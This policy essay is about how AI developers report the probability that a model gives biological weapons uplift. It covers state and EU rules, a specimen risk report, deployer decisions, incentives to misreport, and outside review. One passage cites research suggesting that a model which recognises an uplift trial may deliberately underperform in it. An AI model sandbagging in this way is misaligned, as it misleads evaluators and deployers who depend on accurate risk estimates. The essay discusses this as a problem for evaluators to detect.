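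New York came closer to setting a limit. Its original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but an amendment in March 2026 removed the prohibition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The word "unreasonable" was as vague as any developer's label, though courts could have given it a meaning that applied to every developer. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law gives a new state office the power to make rules.

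Under all three sets of rules, then, developers set their own thresholds and are mainly expected to explain them. In June, Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposing that government have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under one option, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, the agency might have no power to act on its own view of the risk.

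That protection would again let the evaluator set the threshold, because choosing the word "significant" could stop a release. Legislators could avoid this by setting a numerical limit and having evaluators estimate whether a model exceeds it. The proposal would also cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It could exclude a small publisher of weights like Deployer C, whose release might do the most harm.

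## What should a report contain, and who should check it?

If the law lets developers set their own thresholds as long as they explain them, everyone else depends on what the explanation contains. Deployers A, B and C need the probability of dangerous uplift, with enough detail to judge how much to trust it. The main reporting standards cover much of that detail but not the probability.

### What existing rules require

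*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover most of what a reader needs to interpret a score. A developer has to name the exact version it tested, describe its elicitation methods, list the safeguards that were active and give a measure of uncertainty. It also has to explain which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. The developer should also describe any notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results and state how long those people had before release.

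The standard covers tests that a model takes alone. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for uplift trials, and that a report can satisfy it even if the risk assessment is badly flawed. A developer can also satisfy it without giving a probability. In one of their sample answers, a score below 60% is "strong evidence" that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That could leave a 5% or a 15% chance of danger, and Deployer B would stay open at 5% and restrict at 15%.

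The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists uplift trials among its methods. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but need not use numbers. They may give a rating such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore comply without changing the labels it uses now.

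The Code is stricter about evidence. The developer must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. It must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited, provide at least five random samples from each relevant test, and list foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would fail. It must also leave a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is hard to do without a record of its past estimates.

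Most of this information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under a separate chapter, companies that build on a model can request technical documentation, but it need not include an uplift estimate.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers do not have to disclose, as choices, what they count as safe or when they stop testing. The Code partly meets this objection, because developers must keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. But the public and deployers cannot make that request.

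In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* made nine recommendations for applying the rules to biology. GovAI found that developers' methods, baselines and formats differ too much for easy comparison, and that programmes for trusted users get less consistent attention than ordinary releases. It wants developers, as priorities, to:

- evaluate the risks of trusted-access programmes
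- monitor models after release and report incidents
- report how well safeguards resist misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report uplift in a standard format

The first of these would help Deployer A, which serves vetted laboratories. A standard format would help all three deployers compare models. But none of the five priorities requires a probability of dangerous uplift, so developers might meet them with a standard table of labels.

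### A specimen report

An evaluator could meet most of these demands and give the probabilities on one page. The example below is for the invented model. It adds a third group to the earlier trial. The 100 people in this group used the model with its safeguards on, and three succeeded.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | MEDIUM (20% to 60% probability that the model, without safeguards, at least doubles a novice's chance of success) |
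| Model | Version 1.0 with web search |
| Testing | November 2026, by an outside laboratory paid by the developer |
| Task class | A harmless stand-in for one stage of a dangerous biology project |
| Baseline | A search engine and no AI model |
| Participants | 300 science graduates with no laboratory experience, 100 in each group |
| Successes | 3 at baseline, 5 with the model without safeguards, 3 with safeguards |
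| Confidence | Low. Only 11 people succeeded, other starting assumptions give 0.10 to 0.44 for a doubling without safeguards, and graders passed two of four borderline attempts |
| Elicitation | Moderate. Specialists spent two weeks on prompts and tools, but did not train the model further. Allowing for better methods raises 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Safeguard testing | Weak. No expert tried to get past the filters |
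| Not covered | Trained scientists, other stages of the project |
| Withheld | Details of the task, which an outside reviewer has seen |
| Forecast | 0.36 that a repeat with 1,000 people per group finds at least a doubling |
| Expires | 31 January 2027 with safeguards, 31 May 2027 without, or at once if the developer changes the model or its tools |

| Size of uplift | Probability without safeguards | Probability with safeguards |
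|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| At least double | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| At least triple | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| At least fivefold | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The range is printed beside the label because a glossary does little to change how people read a word. Even with the range there, A needs the second table because A's threshold of 0.40 is in the middle of that range.

Results without safeguards matter even to a deployer that would never switch the safeguards off. Samadi points out that if a developer emphasises only the results with safeguards, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. The result with safeguards expires four months earlier because developers often change their filters. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how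 they compare, which is another reason to describe the test and not only report that the safeguards passed.

A fuller report should also state whether the evaluator checked for deliberate underperformance by the model. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that recognises an uplift trial may do worse in it, and suggest that this could explain a dip in the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How A, B and C would read it

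We again assume that a filter costs each deployer 1 unit and full restriction costs 4. The specimen now includes a measured result for the filter, so the deployers no longer need to assume that it averts 60% of the loss. The table shows the expected total losses, calculated using the probabilities of at least a doubling.

| Deployer | Open, no safeguards | Open with safeguards | Fully restricted |
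|---|---|---|---|
| A, vetted laboratories | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4 |
| B, public service | 14.4 | 7.8 | 4 |
| C, downloadable weights | 144 | Not possible | 4 |

Deployer A should use the filter. If the filter always removes the same share of the risk, it is A's best choice at any probability from about 0.19 to 0.64, so A does not have to decide whether 0.36, 0.44 or 0.52 is the best estimate. If the most sceptical estimate of 0.10 were right, the filter would leave A only about half a unit worse off than staying open. The "Not covered" entry, which lists trained scientists, is a bigger problem for A, so A should ask for a trial with people like its own users.

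Deployer B should choose full restriction for now, but it would prefer a better filter if that filter brought the probability of a doubling below 0.075. It should have an expert attack the filter before relying on such a result, because a public service will attract people who try harder than the participants did.

Deployer C can ignore the results with safeguards, because its users could remove the safeguards. Every estimate in the specimen is far above C's threshold of 0.01. The estimate expires in May, but copies of the weights would still be circulating years later, when people will have better tools for using them. So even with a reassuring estimate, C would need a forecast of what the model could do over that longer period.

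### Why readers may not believe the number

A developer reports on a product it wants to sell. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer can also mislead people without falsifying anything, for example by reporting only the tests it ran with safeguards on.

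In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much someone can learn from a better-informed person with different interests. Suppose the developer knows the probability of dangerous uplift, and readers initially think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer wants readers' estimate to be too low by some amount b and faces no penalty for lying. Readers know all this except the probability itself.

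Readers then can't believe an exact number. If b were 0.10 and readers took reports at face value, a developer that knew the probability was 0.36 would report 0.26. Readers would expect this and add 0.10 back, so the developer would subtract more, and so on.

Coarse labels can still be credible. The greatest number of labels, N, that readers can believe is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

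| How much too low the developer wants the estimate (b) | Credible labels | Dividing lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 |

With two labels, readers who see "low" estimate a probability of 0.35, the middle of the lower range, and those who see "high" estimate 0.85. A developer that knows the probability is 0.80 would like them to estimate 0.70. It reports "high" because 0.85 is closer to 0.70 than 0.35 is. The developer would understate the probability by 0.10 if it could, but reporting "low" would mislead readers by far more than it wants to.

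The widest label is always at the safe end. Even when b is only 0.02, the lowest label covers every probability from 0 to 0.36, including B's and C's thresholds. b would have to be about 0.00001 for a label to cover only probabilities below 0.01. The exact boundaries between labels depend on the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, which is unrealistic for many models. Still, the result is a reason for readers to infer less from a seller's "low" than from its "high".

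In the model, developers can lie without consequences, so publishing labels, as they do now, may tell readers as much as they could believe anyway. Real developers take a risk when they lie, because employees may leak the truth, courts may punish fraud, and other people can repeat some of the tests. The model is therefore a better argument for making misreporting riskier, or for having someone else do the reporting, than for giving up on numbers.

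### What outside review would change

An outside evaluator with less at stake in the answer than the developer can convey more information. In the model, an evaluator with b = 0.02 can use five credible labels, while a developer with b = 0.10 can use two. An evaluator with no stake could give the exact probability.

Few evaluators are that independent, because they need developers to give them access and often to pay them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that access varies by developer, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing requires developers to act on the findings. SecureBio, which does such evaluations, would gain from its proposal to require them for any model the US government buys or deploys. A regulator can remove part of evaluators' conflict of interest by paying for the tests. SecureBio (2026) announced that the AI Office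 had hired a group that includes it and GovAI to develop biological evaluations. In November, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps to fill.

Review can deter misreporting if the penalty is large enough. If a developer would gain 4 units by understating a probability, and a reviewer would catch this one time in five, the penalty must be more than 20 units for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. A reviewer who can only publish a mild disagreement will not deter much misreporting.

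Reviewers can catch more errors when they have more access. METR found a miscount and overly coarse survey answers by examining Anthropic's evidence. To check the elicitation, reviewers also need the model, ideally without safeguards, and enough time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty. A developer that does not want to find an evaluator may be able to use this exception.

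Even giving reviewers good access does not make a trial repeatable. Anterola and colleagues note that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts and that nobody can independently replicate them. Reviewers could at least regrade the attempts, as SecureBio and RAND effectively did for the eight-week laboratory trial.

### What forecasts and scores would change

If someone repeats the trial with 1,000 people per group, readers can give the forecast in the specimen a Brier score.

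Suppose a developer wants readers to estimate b too low but also cares about its score, and readers take its report at face value. If it measures both errors by their squares and gives its score w times as much weight, it does best by lowering its report by

b / (1 + w)

With b at 0.10 and w at 4, it lowers the report by 2 percentage points instead of 10. That would be accurate enough for B at 0.36, since B would also restrict at 0.34. But it could still be disastrous for C, which would publish weights it should hold back if the true probability was 0.02 and the developer reported 0.

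Scoring takes many forecasts to detect small biases. A developer might also choose to forecast only easy questions. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the questions and recording the developer's forecasts before the trial begins. It should also count a missing forecast as 50%, so that developers cannot protect their scores by skipping hard questions.

Over the next few years, outside review would probably help more than scoring evaluators' predictions, because reviewers can find a weak test before a release. Scores would help deployers decide which evaluators to believe, and would also put pressure on reviewers, who now rarely have to make predictions.

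### What Anthropic may leave out

Readers who know that a developer has a test result will tend to assume the worst if the developer doesn't publish it. This gives a developer with good results a reason to publish them. But a developer with a bad result can claim to be withholding it for safety, so readers need someone they trust to see what was withheld.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy lists four main reasons for removing material from its Risk Reports: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly, though it expects many explanations to be "very high-level".

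Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are fairly strong. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisations should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue or reputation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, although different reviewers may see different sections. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they agree with the redactions. They must keep confidential details private but can otherwise criticise the report and the review process freely.

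The rules for when Anthropic must use these reviewers are much weaker. Anthropic must get a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and contains redactions that would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. But if a model crossed both weapons thresholds and not the research threshold, Anthropic could heavily redact the evidence without automatically triggering an outside review. The research threshold is a poor trigger for reports on biological uplift, where there is the most reason to withhold details. A better rule would require review whenever redactions prevent readers from checking a weapons estimate.

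Another weakness is that a reviewer's comments can arrive weeks after Anthropic's leadership has approved the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier and may eventually require it. Until then, a cloud host that wants an outside opinion should wait for it, and C should certainly not publish anything beforehand.

Anthropic also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Employees know the company better than any outside reviewer, but they have a financial stake in it through their salaries and often shares.

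### Showing deployers more than the public

Under the EU Code, regulators see the full report and the public sees a summary. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as AISI, which then publishes a statement about them. Neither arrangement gives deployers like A and B more than the public gets, although they, unlike most readers, have to make a decision.

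A developer could add a level for vetted deployers:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Public | The label and its range, baseline, participants, confidence and its reasons, expiry date |
| Vetted deployers | Exceedance probabilities, successes by level of skill, results of expert attacks on the safeguards |
| Regulators and outside reviewers | The tasks, all redacted text, and the model without safeguards |

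Many models would share the same public label, so it would be harder for attackers to rank them, while B would still get the 0.36 it needs. The attack results should include how often the safeguards failed, without explaining how they failed.

Vetting could let the developer use security as an excuse to exclude deployers that compete with it. Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely. Small deployers, possibly including C, might not have the staff or patience to apply, and C's mistakes would be the hardest to undo. A regulator or outside body would judge who qualifies more fairly than the developer would. The public label might be enough for C, because even the bottom of the label's range is 20 times C's threshold.

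Keeping the probabilities secret would also make it harder for the public to score them. The outside body could keep the exact forecasts and publish them with their scores once newer models have made the report useless to an attacker.
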